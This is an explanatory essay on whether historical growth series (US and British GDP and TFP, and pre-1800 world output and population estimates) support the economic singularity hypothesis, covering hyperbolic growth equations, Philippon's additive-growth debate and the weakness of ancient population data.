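# Historical growth data and the singularity hypothesis

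## What would a growth series have to look like to support the singularity hypothesis?

The singularity hypothesis holds that better technology makes it easier to produce still better technology, so economic growth rises without levelling off. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for example by going to infinity. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his mathematician friend, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human life could not go on as before. The statistician Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described how this could happen. A machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines,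 so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Neither man was talking about economic statistics, so anyone testing the idea against growth data must first decide what it implies about growth and which series should show it.

### Three claims under one name

People use the term "singularity" for at least three claims about growth. The first is that growth is already accelerating. The second is that growth accelerated over most of history, has stopped accelerating for now, and will accelerate again. The third is that a future technology will break a growth trend that may have been steady until then.

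In 2026 several business leaders asserted that the acceleration had begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) summarized the view among Silicon Valley's leaders that AI now drives change faster than people can keep up with. The payments company Stripe told its investors much the same in August, as *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) first reported. According to Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*, Stripe's executives conceded that the term was vague but pointed to shifts in long-term trends, including a sharp rise in the rate at which people were founding firms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that "the singularity is here". *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44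 Trillion* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that he cited the progress of AI systems on problems in mathematics, physics and biology. Neither the number of new firms nor the progress on these problems measures output, though both may lead to higher output later.

The IMF's own version is much more cautious. WAM's *IMF says AI could transform economic policy* (2026) reports that the IMF estimates AI-related investment added about half a percentage point to US growth in 2025, and that it says the pickup in US productivity growth over several years "may in part" reflect early use of AI.

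The claim that acceleration will resume rests on a much longer record. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* argues that world output took less and less time to double over most of the past two thousand years, that growth then slowed for about forty years, and that "the smart money" is still on acceleration continuing eventually. It treats this as less speculative than projecting the recent slowdown forward forever.

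In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus examined the claim about a future break in growth. In his version, once computation and AI cross some boundary, improvements cascade through the economy and growth accelerates sharply. His tests suggested that the boundary was not near. Good's argument also implies a future break, since the explosion cannot start before somebody builds the machine.

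### What the measures measure

Real gross domestic product (real GDP) is the value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. Statisticians don't count a carmaker's tyre purchases separately, for example, because the price of a new car already includes its tyres and they would be counted twice. Much of the very long-run work relies on gross world product (GWP), the sum of real GDP over all countries.

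Real GDP can rise simply because there are more people. GDP per person corrects for this, and *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr) uses it to approximate living standards. But GDP per person can still rise because people work longer hours or more of them have jobs. Labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, corrects for this too. The San Francisco Fed (2026) compares labour productivity growth with the dates of key innovations in electricity to look for signs of that technology's effect.

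Output per hour can still rise because each worker has more machinery of a familiar kind. Economists try to remove that effect too by calculating total factor productivity (TFP) growth. They subtract the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of national income, from the growth of output. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, hours worked by 1% and capital by 3%, and the owners of capital receive a third of national income. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves TFP growth of about 1.3% a year.

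Of these measures, TFP comes closest to measuring technological change. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) describes technology in economists' models as the efficiency of turning inputs into output, such as the know-how to make a smartphone rather than the phone itself. But TFP is calculated as a remainder, so it also includes whatever statisticians fail to capture in their figures for labour and capital, as well as their errors. It also requires data on hours and capital, which nobody has for the distant past. Studies that look back more than a century or two must therefore use GDP per person or GWP, which are weaker evidence about technology. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, as Roodman notes, so GWP growth before then was mostly population growth. It is evidence about technology only to the extent that better farming allowed more people to live.

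The choice of series can change the answer. In the United States, GDP per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). A country's total GDP growth can therefore slow while its growth per person stays steady. A good deal of writing on the singularity, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil's on his "law of accelerating returns", draws much of its evidence from the progress of particular technologies, which is not a measure of output.

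### Levels, growth rates and logarithmic plots

The level of output is an amount, such as $30 trillion a year. The growth rate is the percentage by which that amount rises in a year. If an economy produces 100 units a year and adds 3 more every year, its output keeps rising but its growth rate falls, from 3% at the start to 1.5% when output reaches 200. To keep growing at 3%, it would have to add 6 units a year by that point.

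Acceleration here means a rising growth rate. The second economy's growth rate does not rise, but its curve still gets steeper on an ordinary graph. A logarithmic vertical axis avoids this confusion because it spaces equal ratios equally, so the distance from $1 billion to $10 billion is the same as from $10 billion to $100 billion. Constant percentage growth then appears as a straight line, which is steeper for a higher rate. The line bends upward if growth accelerates and flattens if it slows.

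A one-off gain in output can also look like acceleration for a while. Suppose a new technology raises output by a total of 10% and takes ten years to spread. It adds about one percentage point to growth in each of those years and nothing afterwards. On the logarithmic plot, the line rises more steeply for ten years and then continues above its old path and parallel to it. During those ten years, nobody could tell this gain from a lasting move to a higher growth rate, or from a growth rate that will keep rising. Self-feeding technology implies only the growth rate that keeps rising.

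### The growth equation

The simplest way to write down growth that feeds on itself is to let the growth rate depend on the level of output:

g = s·y^B

Here y is output, g is its growth rate, and s and the exponent B are constants. When output rises by 1%, the growth rate rises by about B% of its current value. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this form to world population, and Roodman built his model of GWP on it.

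If B is zero, y^B equals 1 whatever the level, and the growth rate is always s. This is exponential growth. If B is above zero, every doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, by the same factor. The doubling times then shrink like the terms of the series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which has infinitely many terms but a finite sum. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years, and output goes to infinity on a definite date. This is hyperbolic growth. (A negative B would describe an economy whose growth fades as it gets larger.)

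The solution of the equation shows where the date comes from. If output today is y₀ and its growth rate today is g₀, output after t years is

y = y₀·(1 − B·g₀·t)^(−1/B)

The bracket shrinks to zero, and output becomes infinite, when t = 1/(B·g₀). The date therefore depends only on today's growth rate and on B. Take an economy that grows by 3% a year now:

| | B = 0 | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
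| First doubling takes | 23 years | 19 years | 17 years |
| Second doubling | 23 years | 13 years | 8 years |
| Third doubling | 23 years | 9 years | 4 years |
| Fourth doubling | 23 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| Growth rate after four doublings | 3% | 14% | 48% |
| Years from now to infinity | never | 61 | 33 |

The middle column uses Roodman's preferred estimate of B for GWP since 10,000 BCE. The curve explodes for any positive B, even one far below 1, and a smaller B only delays the explosion.

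The early decades of the middle column would look ordinary. The growth rate rises from 3% to 3.6% in the first ten years, a change that one recession or boom could easily hide, and it passes 20% only about nine years before the end. A decade or two of data can therefore hardly distinguish a B of 0.55 from a B of zero. The test needs a wide range of output levels, because growth in the equation depends on the level of output, not the date. If output doubles enough times in the record, one can plot the logarithm of the growth rate against the logarithm of output. If the equation holds, the points scatter around a straight line with slope B.

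Roodman uses a toy example to show why B might be above zero. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills alone would double output, as if a second copy of the economy had appeared. Doubling technology doubles output again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so in the next generation each input gains 4 units. This triples each input, from 2 to 6, and raises output ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have grown exponentially, from 1 to 2 to 4.

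In the toy economy, each input equals the square root of output, and investment adds to each input an amount proportional to output. If investment flows continuously instead of once a generation, each input grows at a rate proportional to output divided by its square root, which is the square root of output. Output grows at twice that rate, so its growth rate is also proportional to its square root, and B in the equation is 0.5.

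The most important step is the one from output back to technology. Robert Solow's growth model from the 1950s, still the standard starting point, omits it. In his model, technology improves at a fixed rate, such as 1% a year, however rich the society becomes, and growth settles into a steady rate. When Roodman lets output feed back into every input, growth usually explodes under assumptions he calls broadly plausible, though rigid. This can happen even if new ideas are getting harder to find. Such models make it reasonable to look for acceleration, but they cannot show whether the feedback in a real economy is strong enough to be visible in the figures.

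### What each claim predicts

If growth is already accelerating, logarithmic plots of GDP, labour productivity and TFP should all bend upward in recent years. The distinction between GDP and productivity matters for the IMF's half a percentage point, because firms' spending on data centres counts towards GDP when they build them, whether or not the computers ever raise productivity. An investment boom can therefore lift GDP growth for some years without any change in the pace of technological progress.

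A larger acceleration would be visible sooner. A gentle one along the curve with B at 0.55 would stay hidden for a decade or more, but some current forecasts are steeper. Clark cited an Anthropic scenario in which US GDP rises from just over $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) describes the rise as almost 50%, but from Asianet Newsable's more exact starting figure of $30.77 trillion it is 43%. Over four years, that is about 9% growth a year, if the figures are net of inflation. This is less than half of Nordhaus's 20% threshold for a singularity, but it would show up in the national accounts within a year or two. Clark presented the scenario as conditional and said it "sounds very outlandish", so GDP falling short of it would not refute his broader claim.

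The resumption claim mainly predicts that, over many past centuries, doubling times shrank and the growth rate rose with the level of output. The doubling times for world output listed in *Hyperbolic growth* follow this pattern up to 1975: about 600 years up to 1570, then 200, then 100, then 40 years up to 1900, and only 15 years up to 1975. The next doubling took 20 years and the one after that took longer still. For the future, the post sketches doublings of 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 years, each about half as long as the last, which corresponds to a B of about 1 in the equation. The author has "little idea" whether this will begin in 2025, 2045 or 2075. That makes the forecast hard to refute, since any stretch of steady growth can count as part of the pause. But with B at 0.55, the growth rate should rise by nearly half with every doubling of output, so each doubling without such a rise is evidence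 that the old relation between level and growth no longer holds.

A future break in growth is compatible with any past series, whether the line on the logarithmic plot is straight or bends. Growth data alone can therefore confirm this claim only after the break has happened. Testing it beforehand requires other evidence, and for Nordhaus the key question is how easily information can substitute for conventional inputs in production.

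None of the three claims requires output to become infinite. No economy can produce an infinite amount in a year, so a hyperbolic curve can hold only for a limited period and must fail before the date when it reaches infinity. Von Foerster and his colleagues extended their population curve to that point, Friday 13 November 2026, evidently as a joke. Roodman notes that the growth rate of world population peaked in 1968, eight years after they published, and has since fallen by half. He interprets the infinity as a sign that the model is outside the range where it is accurate, because something it omits has begun to matter. For instance, inventions take time to spread, and a simulation that moves in finite steps produces very large numbers but never an infinite one. In another of his simulations, explosive growth uses up natural resources and is followed by a collapse.

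Growth can also accelerate without reaching infinity at a particular date. In 1988 the demographer Ronald Lee published a model of population and technology whose solutions are double exponentials. Roodman points out that these can grow ever faster yet remain finite at every date. The hyperbolic curve's absurd end point is therefore a reason to distrust the date it gives, but not to dismiss the acceleration in the historical figures.

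## Has growth accelerated in the United States and other leading economies?

The United States is the best place to look for an acceleration in the modern record. For most of the past century it has been the frontier economy, with the highest level of technology and income. A poorer country can speed up its growth for decades by adopting machines and methods that others already use. The United States has far less to copy, so a rising growth rate there would be better evidence that technology itself was advancing faster.

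### The American record since 1870

US GDP per person since the late nineteenth century lies close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The economist Charles Jones, in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, plots it up to 2014 beside a line that rises by 2.0% a year. His data come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis for 1929 onward and from the economic historian Angus Maddison for earlier years.

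Averages for shorter periods differ a little. The figures for growth per person in the table below come from *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) and *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones 1995). The TFP figures come from *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2022). The 1890–1933 figure follows from Philippon's estimate that TFP rose by about 75% over those years.

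| Period | US GDP per person, growth per year | US TFP, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.75% | |
| 1890–1933 | | 1.3% |
| 1929–1987 | 1.75% | |
| 1947–2019 | | 1.45% |
| 1950–1970 | 2.20% | |
| 1970–1994 | 1.74% | |

All the average growth rates for GDP per person are within 0.3 percentage points of 2%. Growth was fastest in the 1950s and 1960s and then fell back to its pre-1929 rate.

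Growth in TFP, the measure closest to technological change, slowed over the postwar period, though the average doesn't show it. In a series by the economist John Fernald, which leaves out the gains from better education, TFP growth fell from around 2% a year in the early 1950s to 0.5% after 2010. Philippon estimates that the growth rate fell by an average of 0.026 percentage points a year between 1947 and 2019, a decline more than three times its standard error.

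Total GDP growth has slowed much more than growth in GDP per person because population growth has fallen. If GDP per person had grown at a constant 1.7% a year, total growth would still have dropped from 4.6% a year in the 1820s to 2.4% in the 2010s. Using Maddison's data, the blog Nintil calculates that since 1800 GDP per person has grown by 1.76% a year and population by 1.47%, which together make about 3.3% for total GDP. (Nintil gives 3.54%, which is more than the two components allow.) The long slowdown in total growth is therefore mostly demographic and provides little evidence about technology.

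A line that looks straight on a logarithmic scale is also weaker evidence of constant growth than it seems. US population growth halved over the period that Nintil plots, yet the population curve still looks almost straight. The blog also adds noise, several temporary bumps and a 10% rise in the growth rate in 1950 to an exponential curve, and an ordinary exponential still fits the result well. Over a century or more, the total rise is so large that moderate changes in the growth rate are hard to see and have to be measured.

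### A forecast from 1929

In the 1995 paper, Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US GDP per person from 1880 onwards and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5% too high, even though the Great Depression and a world war came in between. It is too high since growth averaged 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% afterwards.

If the economist had instead used the accelerating curve from the previous section, with B at 0.55 and growth starting at 1.81% in 1929, he would have predicted growth of 4.3% a year by 1987 and GDP per person about 75% above its actual level. This is only a rough guide to the size of the error, because Roodman estimated that value of B for total world output.

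Jones backed the exercise with formal tests on annual growth rates from 1880 to 1987. A trend fitted to the growth rates rises by only 0.013 percentage points per decade, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only about a quarter of a shock to growth carried over to the next year, so it had almost no effect on growth a few years later.

But these tests are not precise. Average growth was 0.1 percentage points higher in 1950–1987 than in 1880–1929, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −1.69 to +1.88 points. Growth could have doubled between the two periods without the test detecting it. The accelerating curve in the comparison above implies average growth of about 3.1% in 1950–1987. That is 1.3 points higher than in 1880–1929, a difference well inside the interval. The level forecast is much clearer evidence against that curve, but it has no standard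 error.

Jones also searched the years from 1896 to 1970 for a date at which average growth might have shifted. The best candidate was 1933, with growth 1.6 points higher afterwards, and even this shift was not statistically significant. Annual growth rates jump about so much that a change nearly as large as the average itself can disappear in the noise. (1933 was also the low point of the Depression, so growth measured from there includes the recovery.)

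The test is much stronger against the theories Jones designed it for. In several growth models from around 1990, TFP growth is proportional to the number of people doing research. Between 1950 and the late 1980s, the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development rose from under 200,000 to almost a million. In Japan, the number more than tripled in just over two decades. If the models were right, American TFP growth should have risen about fivefold, say from 2% a year to 10%, and no plausible amount of noise could obscure such a large increase. Instead, TFP growth showed no clear trend in the United States and Germany and fell in France and Japan.

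Jones tested another group of models, in which a permanent increase in the investment rate permanently raises growth. He found that higher investment raised growth for at most eight to ten years. The extra investment raised the level of output, much like the one-off gain from a new technology described earlier.

So the 1995 results rule out a strong, simple feedback from research effort to growth, but not a weaker one or one that an opposing force has cancelled out. Jones thought it would take an astonishing coincidence for the many influences on growth to offset each other so neatly. Economists still disagree about why five times as many researchers produced no faster growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) find that patents per unit of research spending have been rising, while firms' growth has declined after accounting for the growth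 in patents.

The results for other rich countries are less clear. In all fourteen that Jones examined, average growth was higher in 1950–1987 than in 1900–1929, by between 0.6 percentage points (Canada) and 4 percentage points (Japan). The difference was statistically significant in only six countries, five of which had been badly damaged in World War II: Austria, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. Jones suggests that new factories and buildings earned unusually high returns in these five because so many old ones had been destroyed. This explanation does not fit Australia, the sixth country.

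If postwar growth was largely recovery, it should have faded, and in most of these countries it did. Between 1950 and 1988, the growth rate trended downwards in eleven of the fourteen, significantly so in Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. It trended slightly upwards in Canada, Norway and the United Kingdom, but not significantly in any of them. Average growth was higher after the war, but a growth rate that jumps and then declines for four decades fits poorly with the idea that technological progress speeds up further progress.

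### Does productivity grow by percentages or by fixed amounts?

The economic historian Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that American TFP grew fastest between about 1920 and 1970. Philippon quotes his remark that "much of the progress occurred between 1928 and 1950", decades after the invention of electric light and the internal combustion engine. In Gordon's account, many follow-on inventions appeared in the 1930s, such as television and better piston-engined aircraft, while machinery improved because far more electricity and horsepower had become available.

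A newer estimate is similar. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) estimate that the underlying rate of American TFP growth was around 1.5% a year until the 1930s, rose to around 2%, and has drifted down since the 1970s. On these figures, TFP growth peaked in the middle of the twentieth century.

In *Additive Growth*, Philippon argues that the decline since then looks like a slowdown only because economists usually expect TFP to grow by a constant percentage. He thinks it grows by a roughly constant amount. If American TFP is set at 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was 2.45% growth at first, about half that once TFP had doubled, and about 0.9% by 2019.

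In the growth equation from the previous section, constant increments mean that B equals −1, so the growth rate halves whenever the level doubles. Philippon's claim is therefore the reverse of the singularity hypothesis.

Philippon first fit both models to data from 1947 to 1983 and tested how well they forecast the years up to 2019. Both fit the early data about equally well, but the exponential model then overshot by a wide margin, while the additive one stayed close to the actual figures. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence for either model. Philippon estimates that it takes at least ten years of new data to tell them apart.

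He then repeated the comparison for 23 countries, with data from 1890 to 2019. For each year, he updated both models' estimates of the trend, giving the latest observation a weight of 5%, and forecast TFP ten years ahead. The additive model had smaller errors in every country. Across the sample, its typical error was 13% of average TFP, against 17% for the exponential model. For the United States, the additive model's errors were 8.6% at ten years and 14.5% at twenty, against 10.7% and 20.9% for the exponential model.

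If TFP grows by constant increments, living standards still rise by larger and larger amounts, because more productive workers justify more machinery, which raises output per hour further. But the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Assuming a constant population, Philippon calculates that American GDP in 2060 would be twice its 2020 level under the exponential model and 1.59 times that level under the additive one. These figures imply annual growth of about 1.7% and 1.2% respectively.

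The paper drew much criticism online. *Report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Philippon never reports how probable the data are under each model, which is the most direct way to compare them. In *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, a commenter summarizes the post's conclusion that exponential growth fits better over longer periods, and that the linear model's success on recent data has more to do with how it treats random errors than with growth itself.

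The point about errors has some merit. In percentage terms, American TFP growth was much more volatile before the Second World War (a standard deviation of 4.9%) than after it (1.5%). In absolute terms, the volatility hardly changed. A model with shocks of constant absolute size will therefore seem to fit the data better, even if it describes the trend no better.

Jones and colleagues answered much of this in their 2026 paper. They calculated how probable each model's forecasts had made the actual outcomes, using American data from 1890 to 2022 without the war years 1942–1946. They gave the exponential model a starting probability of 90% and deliberately made the probabilities slow to change. The additive model's probability stayed near 10% until about the 1970s and has been close to 100% since, apart from a dip in the 2000s. The additive model also did better when they compared only the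 size of the forecast errors, ignoring the uncertainty around the forecasts, so its treatment of random errors cannot fully explain the result.

They concede that their test might not rule out models that curve upward less than the exponential. Ireland's data fit the exponential model better, though multinational companies distort its GDP, and China's data are inconclusive. The abstract of the paper's NBER version is also more cautious. It reports strong evidence that TFP growth is "conditionally additive" in the United States, but describes the international series only as consistent with this.

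More importantly, the increments have not always been the same size. Philippon finds one break in the American series since 1890, around 1933, which was also the best candidate in Jones's search. With TFP set at 1 in 1890, it rose by 0.017 a year before the break and 0.057 a year after it. The second figure looks too low, because it implies a TFP of only about 6.7 by 2019, while Philippon puts it at around 8. Jones and colleagues estimate a gain of about 0.07 a year since 1950. On either estimate, the yearly gain at least tripled, and the growth rate jumped from about 1% to 3.3% before it began to decline.

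Data that end soon after such a jump can't settle the argument. Robert Solow, whose growth model the previous section described, used figures for 1909–1949 in his 1957 study of American productivity. When Jones and colleagues ran their comparison on those years alone, the probabilities barely changed from their starting values. The case against exponential growth depends almost entirely on data from after 1960. That case is good for those years, but even if it fails, the alternative is steady growth with a slowdown, which isn't acceleration either.

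### Britain before the United States took the lead

Britain led the world in technology before the United States did, and its record contains an acceleration that is mostly absent from the American record. Philippon uses estimates of British GDP per person from the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work. Nobody has measured British capital and hours that far back, so he derives a stand-in for TFP from GDP per person by assuming that hours per person and the capital share stayed constant. This stand-in shows almost no growth until the seventeenth century. Its yearly increments then change twice, once between 1650 and 1700 and again around 1830.

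If one converts his stand-in back to GDP per person, British growth comes to about 0.4% a year in the eighteenth century and 0.9% between 1830 and 1914. Long-run figures from Our World in Data show the later stages of the acceleration, and a similar one in France:

| Growth of GDP per person, per year | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 1900–1950 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
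| 1950–2000 | 2.4% | 2.8% |

British growth per person was about six times as fast in the late twentieth century as in the eighteenth. Part of the final rise, to 2.4% a year, came from postwar recovery and catch-up with the United States, so that rate probably overstates what Britain could have achieved as the frontier economy. But even the American rate of just under 2% is more than four times the eighteenth-century British rate.

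The early figures probably overstate technological progress as well. The historian Hans-Joachim Voth found that longer working hours contributed substantially to British growth after 1770. More people may also have been taking paid work in the preceding century, as cottage industries spread through the countryside after 1650. Output per hour must have grown even more slowly than 0.4% while hours were rising, which would make the later acceleration in productivity larger.

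Philippon accepts that growth sped up over these centuries. He divides the record into a few long eras. Within each era, TFP rises by a constant yearly increment, and the increment jumps when a general-purpose technology such as electricity spreads through the economy. The increment was 0.35% of TFP at the start of the era that began in 1650, 0.82% in 1830 and 3.26% in 1930. These figures don't describe a single economy, since the first two are for Britain and the last is for the United States. Still, each era began with a faster growth rate than the one before, and the rate then fell until the next jump because the constant increment became a smaller share of TFP.

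He estimates a 0.5% to 1% chance of a new jump in any year, or about one jump every 100 to 200 years. This estimate is based on only three jumps, so it is little more than a description of the past. His evidence that growth fades between jumps is therefore little help in predicting whether there will be another one, or how large it would be.

An acceleration could also take a while to notice. Philippon calculates that an observer who re-estimated the trend every year would not have recognized Britain's 1830 break in trend until about 1850.

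### The choice of starting year

American growth can appear to accelerate, stay nearly constant or slow down, depending on the starting year. Nintil gives average growth per person of 1.76% a year since 1800 and 1.95% since 1870, which implies about 1.4% a year between 1800 and 1870. The other periods in this comparison come from Jones's 2002 paper.

| Starting year | Average growth per person from then on | Earlier part | Later part |
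|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 1.76% | 1.4% (1800–1870) | 1.95% (since 1870) |
| 1870 | 1.95% | 1.75% (1870–1929) | 1.95% (1950–1994) |
| 1950 | 1.95% (to 1994) | 2.20% (1950–1970) | 1.74% (1970–1994) |

Measured from 1800, growth rises by more than a third. Measured from 1870, it rises by 0.2 percentage points, far too little to distinguish from chance in such noisy data. Measured from 1950, it falls by nearly half a percentage point. Average growth from each starting year onwards is between 1.7% and 2%, so the averages don't show this change in direction.

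The acceleration is much larger when measured from before 1800. In *The Reality of Economic Growth*, DeLong estimates that world output per person grew by perhaps 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1800, roughly 1% in the nineteenth century and about 2% in the twentieth. Jones's test begins in 1880, when much of this rise had already happened in the frontier economies, so it could not have detected most of the acceleration.

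The right starting year depends on the claim. Testing whether growth has ever accelerated requires data from the centuries before 1870, and those data show that it clearly has. They can't show that growth is accelerating now, because slow early growth makes the long-run trend slope upwards even if growth has been flat or falling for decades. The postwar figures matter most for whether growth is accelerating now, and up to 2019 they show American TFP growth falling.

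## How reliable are estimates of world output before 1800?

Nobody kept national accounts before the modern era, so economists estimate early world output by multiplying estimates of population and average output per person. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (De Long, 1998) multiplies a world population of 170 million in AD 1 by $109 a head to get $18.5 billion. It also gives a second figure for that year, $68.65 billion, based on the same population at $404 a head. These figures are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for differences in the cost of living between countries.

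### Income per person

De Long calculated world income per person before 1820 from population growth. He compared Angus Maddison's income estimates, which then went back only to 1820, with the growth rate of world population and found that the two rose together from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War. When average income was $1,165 higher, population grew one percentage point a year faster. This fits Thomas Malthus's theory that people who earn more than they need to survive raise more children. De Long assumed that the same relation held before 1820.

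None of his income figures for years before 1820 comes from wages, harvests or prices. The population series he used has 360 million people in both 1200 and 1300, so his estimate of income per person for 1300 is a third below his estimate for 1000.

De Long's method also counts population twice, because faster population growth raises both the number of people and the income he assigns to each. If income per person is held constant before 1500, world output grows by 0.0375% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 and by 0.061% a year between AD 1 and 1500, an increase of about 60% in the growth rate. With De Long's calculated incomes, the two rates are 0.039% and 0.077%, so the growth rate roughly doubles. The larger increase comes from the method and reflects no new evidence.

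Maddison preferred to assume growth rates directly. For 1500–1820 he assumed no growth in income per person in Asia and Africa, 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and 0.2% in Western Europe. De Long also reports a series on this basis, with income fixed at $115 before 1500. The Maddison Project now has regional estimates from AD 1, but Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, found no sound way to combine them into a world total. Our World in Data starts from the World Bank's figure for 1990 and works backwards using growth rates from the Maddison data, so an error in any period's growth rate shifts all the earlier levels.

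These crude income estimates may distort the output series less than one would expect. Hanson (2000) argued that because most people lived near subsistence, a reasonable estimate of population is enough to approximate output. In De Long's figures, income per person rises by only about half between 10,000 BC and 1500, while population rises more than a hundredfold, so the reliability of the output series before 1500 depends mainly on the population figures.

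### The adjustment for new goods

The gap between $109 and $404 for AD 1 comes from how De Long treats goods invented since 1800, not from any disagreement about the ancient world.

Maddison valued past output at recent prices and made no allowance for the narrower choice of goods. His method implies that people today would be no worse off if they could buy only goods that existed in 1800, at today's prices. De Long thought this plainly wrong. He estimated that about three-quarters of world spending goes on types of goods that did not exist in 1800, which implies that the range of goods has grown roughly fourfold. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of goods available. He therefore multiplied the growth of output per person since 1800 by a further factor of about four, a step he called "somewhat arbitrary". His unadjusted figures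 are labelled "ex-Nordhaus", after the economist whose argument inspired the correction.

Since the 1990 level is fixed, the extra growth after 1800 pushes every earlier level down. All the figures up to 1800 shrink by the same factor, so growth before 1800 stays the same. On a logarithmic plot, the early part of the curve slides down without changing shape and the part after 1800 gets steeper:

| Growth of world income per person, per year | Without the adjustment | With the adjustment |
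|---|---|---|
| 1500–1800 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1800–1850 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 1800–1990 | 1.0% | 1.7% |

The adjusted series bends sharply in 1800 partly because De Long's adjustment for new goods starts in that year. He makes no similar adjustment for earlier ones, such as printed books or the potato in Europe. Some correction for new goods is surely right, but the unadjusted series is better for looking for a sudden break around 1800, and *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, uses it. De Long reprinted his paper on Equitable Growth's website in 2014, noting that it needed an update because his thinking had changed.

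### Where the population figures come from

De Long took his population figures from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which proposed that more people produce more ideas and that world population should therefore grow faster as it gets larger. De Long remarked that a different source would have made little difference, since nearly all the long-run estimates were close together, but he added that this did not make them correct.

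The estimates are similar largely because researchers copied them from one another. Newberry traced most of them to McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), which relied heavily on estimates made decades earlier, especially by Josiah Russell in 1948. HYDE, a more recent historical database that Newberry considers the best available, is almost identical to the atlas for years before the mid-twentieth century.

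| Series | Source of population before 1500 | Source of income per person before 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones | Regional estimates, many adapted from older work | None given |
| Kremer | Mainly McEvedy and Jones; Deevey (1960) before 10,000 BC | None given |
| Maddison | Largely McEvedy and Jones | Assumed growth rates |
| De Long | Kremer | Calculated from population growth |

Estimates of early world totals contain very little measured data. Ancient China and Rome conducted censuses, as Roodman points out in his article for Open Philanthropy, so some regional figures began as real counts. For most other places, historians inferred numbers from scattered evidence or assumed a growth rate and worked backwards. The demographer John Durand graded a rival set of estimates, by Colin Clark, from A to D. Most received a D, meaning they were based on assumed growth rates and no specific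 data for the time or place. Outside China, no estimate for a date before 1750 received better than a C. Figures based on assumed growth rates are useless for testing whether growth accelerated, because the test would only recover the assumptions.

McEvedy and Jones were open about how much they guessed. They joked that they had occasionally pulled figures out of the sky, and they based their estimate for the period before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today. Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, concludes that their pre-1500 figures for most countries are "little more than guesses". He also objects that they often inferred a population from their own view of the local economy, which makes those figures a poor proxy for economic growth.

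The researcher Ben Garfinkel made the most detailed challenge to the use of these figures in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). The paper examined the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. As far as Garfinkel could tell, all of Kremer's figures between 10,000 BC and 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

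Garfinkel also found little sign of steady acceleration when he assumed the figures were accurate. He fitted an equation like the one in the first section to population up to 1700 and got a B between roughly −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes both constant growth and considerable acceleration. He put little weight on this result because the data were so poor. He is confident that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but sees almost no evidence that this rise continued a much older trend.

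### Counting radiocarbon dates

Garfinkel considered the archaeological series better founded than the traditional population estimates. Many of the archaeological series use radiocarbon dates. Living things absorb a radioactive form of carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can date charcoal, bone or seeds from an excavation. Archaeologists count how many dates from a region fall in each century or millennium. If a larger population leaves more remains, the count should rise and fall with the number of people.

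The series Garfinkel collected often show isolated bursts of rapid growth between 10,000 BC and AD 1, at different times in different regions. Archaeologists typically attribute these bursts to the start of intensive farming in each region. Garfinkel regards this as weak evidence against steady acceleration, since growth seems to have surged when people changed how they lived.

But counts of dates can change for reasons unrelated to population. Old deposits erode and decay, as Newberry notes. If 0.01% of them disappeared each year, half would be gone after about 7,000 years, and the number of surviving dates would appear to grow by 0.01% a year even if the population had never changed. This is about a quarter of the growth rate in the traditional figures for the period before AD 1. A constant rate of loss would not create a false acceleration, because it would add the same amount to growth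 in every period, but a rate that varied with the age of the deposit could.

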